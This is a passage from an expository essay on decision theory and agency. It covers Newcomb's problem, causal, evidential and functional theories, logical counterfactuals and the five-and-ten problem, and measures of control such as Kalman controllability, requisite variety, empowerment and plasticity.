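| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential theorist reasons that if she takes one box, it is 99% likely to be full, and if she takes both, it is 99% likely to be empty:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So she takes one box. A causal theorist reasons that the predictor has already gone, so an intervention on her act cannot change the probability p that the box is full:

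One box: 1,000,000p

Both boxes: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is. For a functional theorist, an intervention on the output of her decision procedure changes the prediction as well as the act, because the predictor made his prediction by working out what that output would be. Her expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

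A causal theorist therefore thinks she controls whether she gets the $1,000 but not whether she gets the million. A functional theorist thinks she also has a lot of control over whether she gets the million, although no signal travels back in time. The evidential formula contains no notion of control. It lets the contents of the box vary with her act because the act is evidence about them.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives two arguments for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The first is that the agent's act makes no difference to what is in the opaque box, and she gets more by taking both boxes whether it is full or empty. The second is that if she could see inside the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, so she should defer to her better-informed self and take both now.

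However, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that he responds only to the act he expects, not to how the agent arrives at it. They add that the first argument for taking both boxes is circular, because it changes the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed, and whether she should do that is the point in dispute.

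The engineer of a robot that the predictor will inspect tomorrow is in a different position, because her choice of program will affect his prediction. Even by the causal formula, she should install a program that takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would likewise bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the prediction. After the prediction, however, a robot that still uses the causal formula takes both boxes. Everyone agrees that the engineer controls whether the million is in the box, and the dispute is about whether the robot does too.

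### Signs and effects

Critics say evidential theory confuses the signs of an outcome with its causes. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people like smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer, so smoking is a sign of cancer. If smoking is worth $1,000 to someone, survival is worth $1,000,000 and the correlations match those in Newcomb's problem, the evidential formula gives 990,000 for refraining and 11,000 for smoking. An evidential theorist therefore gives up something she enjoys, although doing so cannot remove the lesion. David Lewis called this managing the news. Causal and functional theorists smoke, because the cancer doesn't depend on the act or on the output of anyone's decision procedure.

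Evidential theorists have a good reply to this example. If the lesion works by giving her a craving, she can notice the craving before she decides, and smoking then gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the smoking case is badly confused, and prefer a case where self-knowledge does not help.

A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and considers sending her a letter demanding $1,000. He sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay when she gets the letter, or the house has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, she knows that the house is sound if she pays and has termites if she refuses. By the evidential formula, she should pay.

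But paying does not affect whether she has termites. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she does. If her policy is to refuse, she loses 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,000 on average. If her policy is to pay, she also loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound, which brings the average to $100,900. The evidential formula would also favour refusing if she chose her policy before the letter came. It wrongly favours paying when she applies it afterwards, because, given the letter, her act is evidence about the state of the house but has no influence over it.

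### Betting on the Past

Causal theory gets into trouble when an agent believes in determinism. In a case from Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Alice must take one of two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suppose Alice must choose between two bets whose payoffs depend on P, the proposition that the past state of the world caused her to take Bet 2. If she is certain of determinism, she knows that P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. She will therefore win a dollar with Bet 2 and lose a dollar with Bet 1, so it seems obvious that she should take Bet 2.

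Kment works through the causal calculation. Alice has no influence over the past, so the probability p that P is true stays the same for both bets:

Bet 1: 10p − 1(1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: 1p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever p is, so a causal agent takes it and loses a dollar. The calculation gives weight to a $10 prize that she knows she cannot win, because she could win it only by taking Bet 1 after the past had caused her to take Bet 2.

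In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz traces causal decision theory's problem with determinism to a conflict over what to hold fixed. An agent controls neither the past nor the laws of nature, so both should stay the same when she considers another act. But under determinism the past and the laws together determine her act, so she cannot vary it while holding both fixed. Causal theorists usually follow Lewis, who holds the past fixed and lets a small miracle break the laws.

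One reply is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Cian Dorr has argued that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the past would have been slightly different all along. Schwarz points out that a causal theory built on this view gives the same verdict as Ahmed on Alice's case. Kment then changes the bet so that P is the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, combine with yesterday's actual state to entail that she takes Bet 2. If the laws are held fixed, P no longer varies with her act, and she loses her dollar again.

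Holding the past fixed and letting the laws differ creates another problem. Suppose someone asks a physicist whether a deterministic theory is true. She is confident that it is, and she wants only to speak the truth. If the theory is true and she says "yes", then on Lewis's account a miracle would have occurred if she had said "no". The theory would then have been false, so "no" would also have been correct. The causal formula therefore never ranks "yes" above "no". Elga (2022) generalises the problem in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. No theory that evaluates acts by supposing that the agent performs them can both require the physicist to say "yes" and always require people to take both boxes in problems like Newcomb's.

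Schwarz also considers changing only the act while keeping the past and the laws fixed, much as an intervention in a structural causal model does. The physicist's "no" would then be false, as it should be. But this scenario is contradictory, because its past and laws entail that she says "yes", and it is unclear what value an agent should assign to a contradiction. The method also doesn't help Alice, because P stays fixed and Bet 1 again looks $9 better.

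McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, blames the trouble causal decision theory has with Ahmed's cases on the way causal theorists handle context. Suppose Fred is standing at the edge of a roof with no net below. One person says that if he had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Each claim seems right in its own context. McNamara builds a causal theory that allows for such shifts in context and gets Ahmed's cases right. A programmer who adopted it would have to specify which context each decision calls for.

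Other causal theorists, including James Joyce, argue that Alice does not face a genuine decision because nobody in her position could regard herself as free. This is little help to an engineer whose robot is offered the two bets, since the robot will do something and she needs to know what it ought to do.

Kment combines the two theories. An agent should use the evidential formula on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine its act, use the causal formula on the opposite assumption, and take a weighted average of the results. Alice is certain of determinism, so she takes Bet 2. But accepting this solution means giving up much of what causal theorists wanted to defend. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box comes out $979,000 ahead on the evidential formula and only $1,000 behind on the causal one. If the predictor is equally accurate on either assumption, a weight of 1% on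 the evidential side is enough to make the agent take one box.

Ahmed accepts the evidential answer and the view of choice that goes with it, on which an agent's options, such as Alice's bets, differ in their pasts as well as their futures. This view fits determinism well, but it leaves little of the everyday idea of control, since Alice's bet seems to reveal which past she already had.

A functional theorist can take Bet 2 and keep more of that idea. P is about what the past leads to, and the past leads to her act through the computation she is now running. A program cannot change its code by running, but what the code leads to depends on what the program computes.

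### When one computation runs in two places

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one works properly and displays 7336, anyone can infer that the other will display the same number, because both depend on the same sum. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is like a second calculator, working out what the agent will decide.

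In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith imagines two deterministic copies of a software agent, light-years apart, that receive exactly the same inputs, so whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. Carlsmith concludes that each can "control" what appears on the distant whiteboard without causal contact or delay.

This matters for an engineer who installs one program in many machines. Suppose two copies must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because that earns it an extra $1,000 whatever the other copy does, so two causal agents get $1,000 each. Two functional agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. For machines that are similar but not identical, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded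 Agency* that control should fall off sharply as the machines' decisions become less correlated, but they leave open how this would work.

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if he predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the large box full. An agent that follows functional theory still leaves the $1,000 after seeing the million, because it chooses what its procedure should output on seeing a full box, and the predictor based his decision on that output. Agents like this average $990,010, and agents that would take both boxes average $11,000. Many people still find this choice hard to accept, because the agent can already see the million and could simply take the $1,000 as well.

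### What if a computation had a different output?

To compare its options, a functional agent has to work out what would follow if its program gave an output it does not give. Suppose the program outputs "one box" on its actual inputs. It does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336, so a world in which the same program outputs "both boxes" on the same inputs is contradictory. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, including that the opaque box is full and that it is empty.

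The formula with do(F = a) avoids this only if someone supplies a graph that shows what depends on F. Engineers can find out what depends on the robot's turn by steering it left and watching, but nobody can make a program return a different value on the same inputs to see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such a change, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal theory.

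Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may be impossible. This shows only that people can reason about an impossibility before they have found the contradiction, so it is less help to a program that has already proved what it will do.

The difficulty also remains if the agent asks what would happen if it ran a different program. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied the agent's actual program. For the prediction to match the new act, the agent must imagine that the predictor predicted as if the actual program behaved differently, which is the same impossible supposition.

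Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could help identify real consequences, perhaps because they should be easier to prove than accidental ones. But *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a small program for which something counts as a consequence under the proposal but intuitively is not one. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor doubts that any account could succeed, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches the contradiction.

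### The five-and-ten problem

The same difficulty arises without predictors or copies. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It has its own source code and the source code of its universe, which simply pays out whichever bill it takes. Write A for the bill it takes and U for what it receives. The program works like this:

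- Search for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y".
- If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
- Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, the program takes the five, even though it looks as though the search should fail and the program should take the ten. The argument uses Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

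1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the program finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so it takes the five.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The program does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well. In logic, "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this much by examining the two pieces of code.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
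7. The program finds the proof and takes the five.

The statement "if A = 10 then U = 0" is logically true, but only because the program doesn't take the ten. It is false as a claim about what would happen if the program did, since U would then be 10. More thinking does not expose the mistake, because the reasoning is circular. The program takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten gives U = 0, and it can prove this only because it takes the five.

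Demski and Garrabrant think the example exposes a gap in our understanding, though they do not expect intelligent machines to fail at choosing between two bills. The gap is that nobody can fully explain how people, who choose the ten easily, evaluate the act they know they will not perform.

### Proposed remedies

Changing the order of the search helps a little. A program that tries short proofs first, and acts on the first one it finds about both bills, will take the ten here because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too. If the universe is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, so the program may find the spurious one first.

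Replacing proofs with probabilities can bring back an earlier problem, because an evidential agent that is certain it will take the five has to divide by zero to evaluate taking the ten. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein prefer Jeffrey's framework in *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (2025), partly because it lets an agent leave out acts it considers impossible. That avoids the division, but an agent wrongly certain that it will take the five would then have no other act to compare with taking the five.

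Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do is not enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a hospital check that costs $1,000. Suppose she expects to take the $1 unless a ray strikes her. Taking the $100 would then mean that a ray had struck, so the evidential formula values that act at 100 − 1,000 = −$900. She therefore takes the $1, as she expected.

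Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each act, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns what the ten pays. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses this for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical claims by running a market among simple betting programs. One of these programs can bet that an act would turn out badly. As long as the agent avoids the act, the bet is void and the program keeps its money, so it can make the same bet again. Forced trials would settle some of these bets. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an act may have different results when it is unpredictable. Suppose a robot applies to be a security guard, and the employer can read its source code. The robot might get away with a single random theft, but the employer would never hire it if it stole as a matter of policy.

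The usual remedy for agents that rely on proofs is the "chicken rule": if the agent proves which act it will take, it does something else. A consistent agent can then never prove in advance that it will take the five, which blocks the spurious argument. Alternatively, the agent can look first for a proof that some act pays 10, then for one that pays 5, and take the first act it finds. A false claim that an act pays 10 cannot justify itself, because the agent would take the act and the actual payoff would refute the claim.

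Neither approach is fully satisfactory. In the Troll Bridge puzzle, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses because the agent's own logic is inconsistent. By another argument from Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing will be disastrous, so it never crosses. A commenter on Taylor's post notes that the chicken rule fails in Troll Bridge even if the agent handles uncertainty about logic well.

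An engineer could also return to causal theory and set A = 10 from outside, much as McCarthy and Hayes cut a part's output line. The payoff is then 10, which solves the problem for the two bills. A reply to *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* points out that the solution offered there amounts to doing this with do(). But cutting one machine's output does not change its copies and predictors, which were the reason for looking beyond causal theory.

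Taylor suggests that the agent should let its source code vary with its policy. If its code is A and A outputs "five", it should suppose that if it had taken the ten, its programmers would have written different code. This supposition creates no contradiction, and a proof that A outputs "five" no longer shows anything about what the agent would get by taking the ten.

Abram Demski objects that such worlds may be too different from ours to guide a decision. Suppose a robot has learned over many trials that the left path gives a reward of 10 and the right path gives 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. The most likely world with such a program might be one where the right path gives 100, and the robot would then go right expecting a reward it would not get. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine the code of a perfect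 optimiser picking the worse path, but agrees that the proposal is not yet a worked-out theory.

### Starting from the agent

Taylor has also tried a more radical approach, which starts with an agent that can observe, think and act. She treats the agent's ability to act as basic, much as Garrabrant and colleagues do, and explains causes and physical laws by what such an agent could test. For example, "if the match is struck, it will light" is a causal claim that an agent could refute by striking the match. Decision theorists usually work in the opposite order. They start from physics, use it to work out what would follow from each act, and define an agent as something that chooses the best act.

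On this approach, "I will take the ten" cannot be a law for the agent, because the agent could refute it by taking the five. The agent can still believe that it runs on a particular deterministic computer, C. This belief would be false if the agent's observations or actions ever differed from C's.

The agent cannot refute the belief by calculating what C will do at noon and then doing something else. It has only C to calculate with, and noon will have passed by the time it has run C's program up to that point. If a faster computer supplies the answer in advance, that answer becomes one of C's inputs, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the forecast on the robot's screen. Taylor concludes that free choice and determinism do not conflict, because the agent cannot know its act before it acts.

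The agent works out what each act would imply, given its beliefs, and picks the act with the best result. In the five-and-ten problem, it believes that taking the five would pay 5 and taking the ten would pay 10. Both beliefs are testable whichever bill it takes, so it takes the ten. If it also believes that a second computer has the same program and inputs as C, it can infer that the second computer will cooperate if the agent does, so it cooperates. For similar reasons, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is perfect. The agent doesn't have to imagine that a mathematical fact is different to reach these decisions.

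But the method shares some problems with its rivals. Taylor later recognised that it allows spurious proofs unless the agent follows something like the chicken rule. She also accepts that the agent would pay the predictor who writes about termites, since it acts on what paying implies rather than what it causes.

Taylor argues that whether a choice is already settled depends on the observer's standpoint. Which way the robot will turn is open for the robot as it approaches the junction, but settled for an engineer who has already run a copy of the program. Critics answer, as List's critics did, that the turn is already settled and the robot just doesn't know it. Taylor replies that every observer, including the engineer, observes from some time and place. That is true, but the engineer can still predict the turn correctly, and the robot could later accept her prediction without changing its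 mind about anything it observed.

Taylor's approach also assumes an agent that can do one thing or another, whereas McCarthy and Hayes wanted to define the sense in which a deterministic program can do so. Her account may help a program that already makes decisions to reason about them, but an engineer would need another definition to determine whether a thermostat has any choices to make.

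## How can the amount of control be measured?

In a Cartesian frame, control is all or nothing, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a meteor strike can take away all of an agent's control. Other definitions treat control as a matter of degree. They depend only on what would follow from each action available to the agent, so they don't require an account of its goals or of free will.

### More and less freedom

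McCarthy sketched a way to order situations by how much freedom they offer. Situation s1 is at least as free as s2 if the agent could bring about, with a single action from s1, any condition it could bring about with a single action from s2. For example, someone who drives to work instead of cycling can still go home afterwards, and can also shop on the way.

The ordering often leaves two states unranked. Suppose the delivery robot can drive from one depot to the school or the hospital, and from another to the school or the station. Neither depot is at least as free as the other, and the definition contains no number that could be used to compare them.

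The amount of control also depends on which conditions we count. McCarthy says that the more money he has, the more models of car he can choose from. But someone with $20,000 can buy a $15,000 car and have exactly $5,000 left in the bank. Someone with $50,000 can't buy a car and have exactly $5,000 left unless there is a car for $45,000. If we count exact bank balances as conditions, the richer person is not at least as free as the poorer one.

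McCarthy adds that people sometimes want fewer choices, as when they burn their bridges or promise to love until death. They may fear that their preferences will change, or the commitment may benefit them now, as it does when an agent binds itself, before Newcomb's predictor arrives, to take only one box.

### Controllability

The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a way to count how many of a system's variables an input can control. It applies to linear systems, which obey an equation of the form

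dx/dt = Fx + Gu.

Here x is a list of n variables that describe the system's state, and u is the input. The matrices F and G specify how the state and the input affect the rate at which the state changes. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, calls a state controllable if some input would take the system from that state to zero in a finite time, and reachable if some input would take the system from zero to that state. If F and G are constant, the same states are controllable and reachable, and the input can reach every state if and only if

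rank (G, FG, F²G, …, Fⁿ⁻¹G) = n.

The rank is the largest number of columns we can pick so that none is a linear combination of the others. The columns of G are the directions in which the input pushes the state directly. The later columns show where the system's own dynamics carry that push.

Suppose the robot drives along a straight road and its motor sets its acceleration u. The two variables are its position p and velocity v, with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. The rows of F are (0, 1) and (0, 0), and G = (0, 1), so FG = (1, 0). Neither G nor FG is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system passes. The motor directly changes only the velocity, but it can control the position through the velocity.

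Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives an electrical circuit that fails. A single voltage u drives both the magnetic flux x1 in an inductor and the charge x2 on a capacitor. With suitable components, the equations are

dx1/dt = −x1 + u

dx2/dt = −x2 + u.

Now G = (1, 1) and FG = (−1, −1), which is a multiple of G, so the rank is 1. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference x1 − x2 shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on u, so the voltage can't affect it, though it can control the sum x1 + x2. Kalman proves that the rank always equals the number of variables the input can control, once we choose coordinates that separate them from the rest. This number doesn't depend on the coordinates we start with.

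This makes the rank a measure of control, but a crude one, because it ignores how large the inputs must be. If the charge decayed at a rate of 1.001 instead of 1, the rank would be 2, although it would take enormous voltages to change the difference much. Kalman's theory even implies that the input can take the system to any reachable state in an arbitrarily short time. The lecture notes *Control Theory* point out that a car can't do this, and explain that the theorem places no upper limit on the inputs. For the robot to travel 100 metres in one second and end at rest, its motor would have to produce about 40 times the acceleration of gravity.

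### Requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby was interested in control that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), limits how well a controller can do this with a given number of responses. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the controller responds to them in the same way. Then even the best controller leaves at least D/R different outcomes. In bits,

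log2(number of outcomes) ≥ log2 D − log2 R.

For example, suppose a crosswind on the bridge pushes the robot 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 centimetres to the right, and the robot can either do nothing or steer 3 centimetres to the left. It should steer only against the three larger pushes, so that it ends up 1, 2 or 3 centimetres off course. Six pushes divided by two responses gives three outcomes. The robot would need six responses, one for each push, to stay exactly on course every time.

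The proof is that a controller with R responses for D disturbances must use the same response for at least D/R of them, and those disturbances all lead to different outcomes.

The law specifies only how many responses a controller needs. A robot that can sound its horn at six volumes has six responses, but none of them will keep it on course. The robot must also sense the wind before it responds, because if it steers the same way every time, it still ends up in six different places.

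### Empowerment

Another approach is to count how many different results an agent can bring about. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure that does this and also allows for chance. The paper starts with the idea of counting available actions, as Othello players do when they try to have as many moves as possible, but different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. An agent that can do a hundred things but always perceives the same result has no control over what it perceives.

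They therefore treat the agent as someone sending messages to its own future. The actions are the signal sent, and what the agent's sensor reads afterwards is the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information the actions could carry to the later reading:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading S before we know the action A, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. Both are in bits, and N equally likely readings give an uncertainty of log2 N. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions.

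If each action has only one result, H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in a later introduction also called *Empowerment*.

Suppose a robot on a square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensor detects which cell it is in. Away from the walls, it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log2 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, and attempting either one leaves the robot where it is. It can therefore reach only three cells, so its empowerment is log2 3, or about 1.58 bits.

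With more moves, the robot can reach more cells. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, shows that n moves in the open give log2(2n² + 2n + 1) bits of empowerment, which is about 3.70 for two moves and 5.93 for five. The paper then adds a box to the grid. If the robot can push the box and sense where it is, five moves give up to 7.79 bits near the box, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the robot can push the box but not sense it, five moves give 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

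A robot can have this much empowerment even if its program is certain to send it north. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" whose actions do not depend on the state of the system. In effect, they cut the line between the robot's program and its wheels, as McCarthy and Hayes did, and count the outcomes that different signals to the wheels could bring about. Salge and colleagues describe these changes to the action as interventions. The action probabilities that give the maximum need not resemble the robot's behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies a version of the measure to people and describes the maximisation as a way to score a situation, not a model of what the person will do.

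### Noise and knowledge

Suppose the robot's wheels are unreliable. It carries out each command with probability 0.8, and otherwise does one of the other four things at random, each with probability 0.05. By symmetry, the maximum comes from choosing all five commands equally often. Before we know the command, all five cells are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2.32 bits. Once we know it, the remaining uncertainty is

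0.8 × log2(1/0.8) + 4 × 0.05 × log2(1/0.05) = 1.12 bits.

The robot's empowerment is therefore 2.32 − 1.12 = 1.20 bits. A fault that affects one command in five removes almost half of the original 2.32 bits, so the faulty robot has less empowerment in the open than a reliable robot has in a corner. If every command made all five results equally likely, the robot's empowerment would be zero.

Any command could now take the faulty robot to any of the five cells, so by the definitions for Cartesian frames it controls nothing. Its empowerment of 1.20 bits better reflects that it usually goes where its program sends it. The measure also gives a sensible result for the meteor. If a meteor has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a reliable robot whatever the robot does, the robot's empowerment falls by one part in a million.

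Knowledge can increase empowerment. In the earlier junction example, a road crew closes one of two roads each morning, and each is equally likely to be closed. Here we record only whether the robot delivers its parcel. If the robot can't read the crew's sign, either turn succeeds half the time, so its empowerment is zero. If it can read the sign, it can choose whether to deliver, which gives it 1 bit. Salge and colleagues report Philippe Capdepuy's general result that an agent's average empowerment never falls when it knows more about the state of the world.

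### Instrumental divergence

Psychologists have long measured a person's control over a reward by how much an action raises the probability of getting it. In *Agency and goal-directed choice*, Liljeholm (2021) argues that a measure of agency cannot be based on reward, because what people want keeps changing. She proposes instrumental divergence, which measures how much the outcomes of the available actions differ, regardless of their value.

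Suppose a room has two levers, one that gives food 70% of the time and one that gives water 70% of the time, and otherwise nothing happens. In a second room, both levers give food 70% of the time. All four levers have the same expected value to someone who is equally hungry and thirsty. But after a large meal, only a person in the first room can switch to getting water.

For two actions with outcome probabilities T1 and T2, let T* be the average of the two. Instrumental divergence is

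½ Σ T1(o) log(T1(o)/T*(o)) + ½ Σ T2(o) log(T2(o)/T*(o)), summed over the outcomes o.

In the first room, T* gives food and water a probability of 0.35 each. Each half of the formula comes to ½ × 0.7 × log2(0.7/0.35) = 0.35, so the divergence is 0.7 bits. In the second room, T1 and T2 are the same, so the divergence is zero.

This divergence equals the information that the choice of lever carries about the outcome when the person chooses each lever half the time. Empowerment is the most information the choice can carry with any proportions, so it is never lower than the divergence. The two are equal in these rooms, but if one lever always gives food and the other gives it half the time, the divergence is 0.311 bits and the empowerment is 0.322 bits.

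People seem to value divergence for its own sake. Liljeholm describes an experiment in which she and Norton had people choose between gambling rooms that differed in average winnings and divergence. In some rooms, participants chose their own gambles. In others, which served as a control, they had to alternate between the gambles on offer, which gave them the same variety of outcomes without a choice. A model that treated divergence as a kind of reward predicted participants' preferences better than models that counted only money. This supports divergence as a measure of something people care about, though Liljeholm does not think it is a complete theory of agency.

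### Plasticity

A robot also needs its surroundings to influence it. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent's plasticity as the amount of information that flows from its observations to its later actions. A robot that always turns left has no plasticity, and neither does one that always decides by tossing a coin. If each road is equally likely to be closed, a robot that reads the crew's sign and takes the open road has 1 bit of plasticity each morning.

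Abel and colleagues treat the environment as a second agent, whose actions are the first agent's observations. An agent's plasticity then equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker and each observes only the other's actions, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

The total information shared by an agent's actions and observations over a period is the sum of two parts, one flowing from actions to observations and the other from observations to actions. This total has an upper limit, so an agent provably cannot maximise both parts at once. For example, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, the two parts can't add up to more than 10 bits.

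They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the far-left room, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse receives the most new information but has no influence. In the far-right room, the lever completely controls the light. The mouse has the most influence there but learns nothing about the random process. The rooms in between give it some of each. The trade-off holds only over the same stretch of time, so the mouse could get both by spending the morning at one end and the afternoon at the other.

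For this theorem, however, Abel and colleagues measure the information that one particular agent's actions actually carry, without maximising over what other agents could do in its place. The robot that reads the sign delivers the parcel every morning, so the result carries no information about which way the robot turned. The robot's actual empowerment over the delivery is therefore zero, even though it could have chosen to fail and its potential empowerment is 1 bit. Ashby's ideal controller has the same problem, because the steadier it keeps the outcome, the less information the outcome carries about what it did.

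The problem affects every deterministic program. Abel and colleagues show that an agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because each observation follows from what has happened so far and tells the agent nothing new. By the same reasoning, if the robot's program is deterministic, each action follows from its history and its actual empowerment is always zero. To credit such a program with control, we have to consider what would happen if it acted differently. The original definition of empowerment does this by maximising over actions.

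### Choosing a horizon and a description

An agent's empowerment depends on how far ahead we look. Salge and colleagues note that with a horizon of one move, an agent locked in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, provided no wall is right next to it. A long horizon can also hide differences. On a ten-by-ten grid without inner walls, the robot can get from any cell to any other in 18 moves. With a horizon of 18 moves or more, its empowerment is therefore log2 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it starts.

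A medium horizon can be informative. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high empowerment over ten moves tended to be closer on average to the rest of the maze. But something just beyond the horizon can make a large difference to an agent without changing its empowerment. For example, a robot's empowerment over five moves is the same whether or not there is an exit six moves away.

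Empowerment also depends on how the states are described. Suppose a robot can move 0.2 metres forward or back along a line, and an engineer rounds its position to the nearest metre. From 1.5 metres it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which she records as 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 metres it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which she records as 1 in both cases, so it has none. Salge and colleagues use this example to show that rounding can create differences that aren't in the world. Without rounding, however, empowerment is infinite if the robot can travel any distance and there is no noise, because an exact distance can carry unlimited information.

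*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the readings to keep the capacity finite, and uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment relative to a time horizon and a convention about resolution. Two robots' empowerment figures are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same noise, sensor, time horizon and resolution.

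### Control over things that don't matter

Empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight. Suppose a robot can make any of 1,024 different scratches on a parcel and can also control whether the parcel arrives. It has 10 bits of empowerment over the scratches but only 1 bit over the arrival, which is what the recipient cares about. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few options. A robot that has to charge in a narrow corner might therefore keep away from the charger.

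An agent can have high empowerment without knowing what each of its actions will do. McCarthy and Hayes's man who doesn't know the President's secret telephone number can still dial any ten digits. If each number reached a different person and he could tell who had answered, he would have log2(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits, of empowerment, even though he could reach the President only by chance. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, whose accuracy depends on the agent's model of the world. The estimate is closer to what the man could do deliberately.

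The original definition of empowerment leaves out effects that the agent doesn't perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Leaving out such effects makes sense for an agent deciding what to do, but an engineer also wants to know about vases that a robot could knock over without sensing it. She should measure how much information the robot's actions can carry to the state of the room, rather than to its sensors.

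## When is an action under the agent's own control?

If a thief takes over the delivery robot by radio and steers it left, the robot's empowerment stays the same, but the turn is the thief's doing. A definition that distinguishes this from a turn the robot makes on its own has to depend on how the turn came about.

### Two conditionals

List's condition of causal control requires an agent's mental states to be the difference-making causes of its actions. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, spell this out with two conditionals. C is a difference-making cause of E if and only if

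- **Positive conditional:** if C were to occur, E would occur.
- **Negative conditional:** if C were not to occur, E would not occur.

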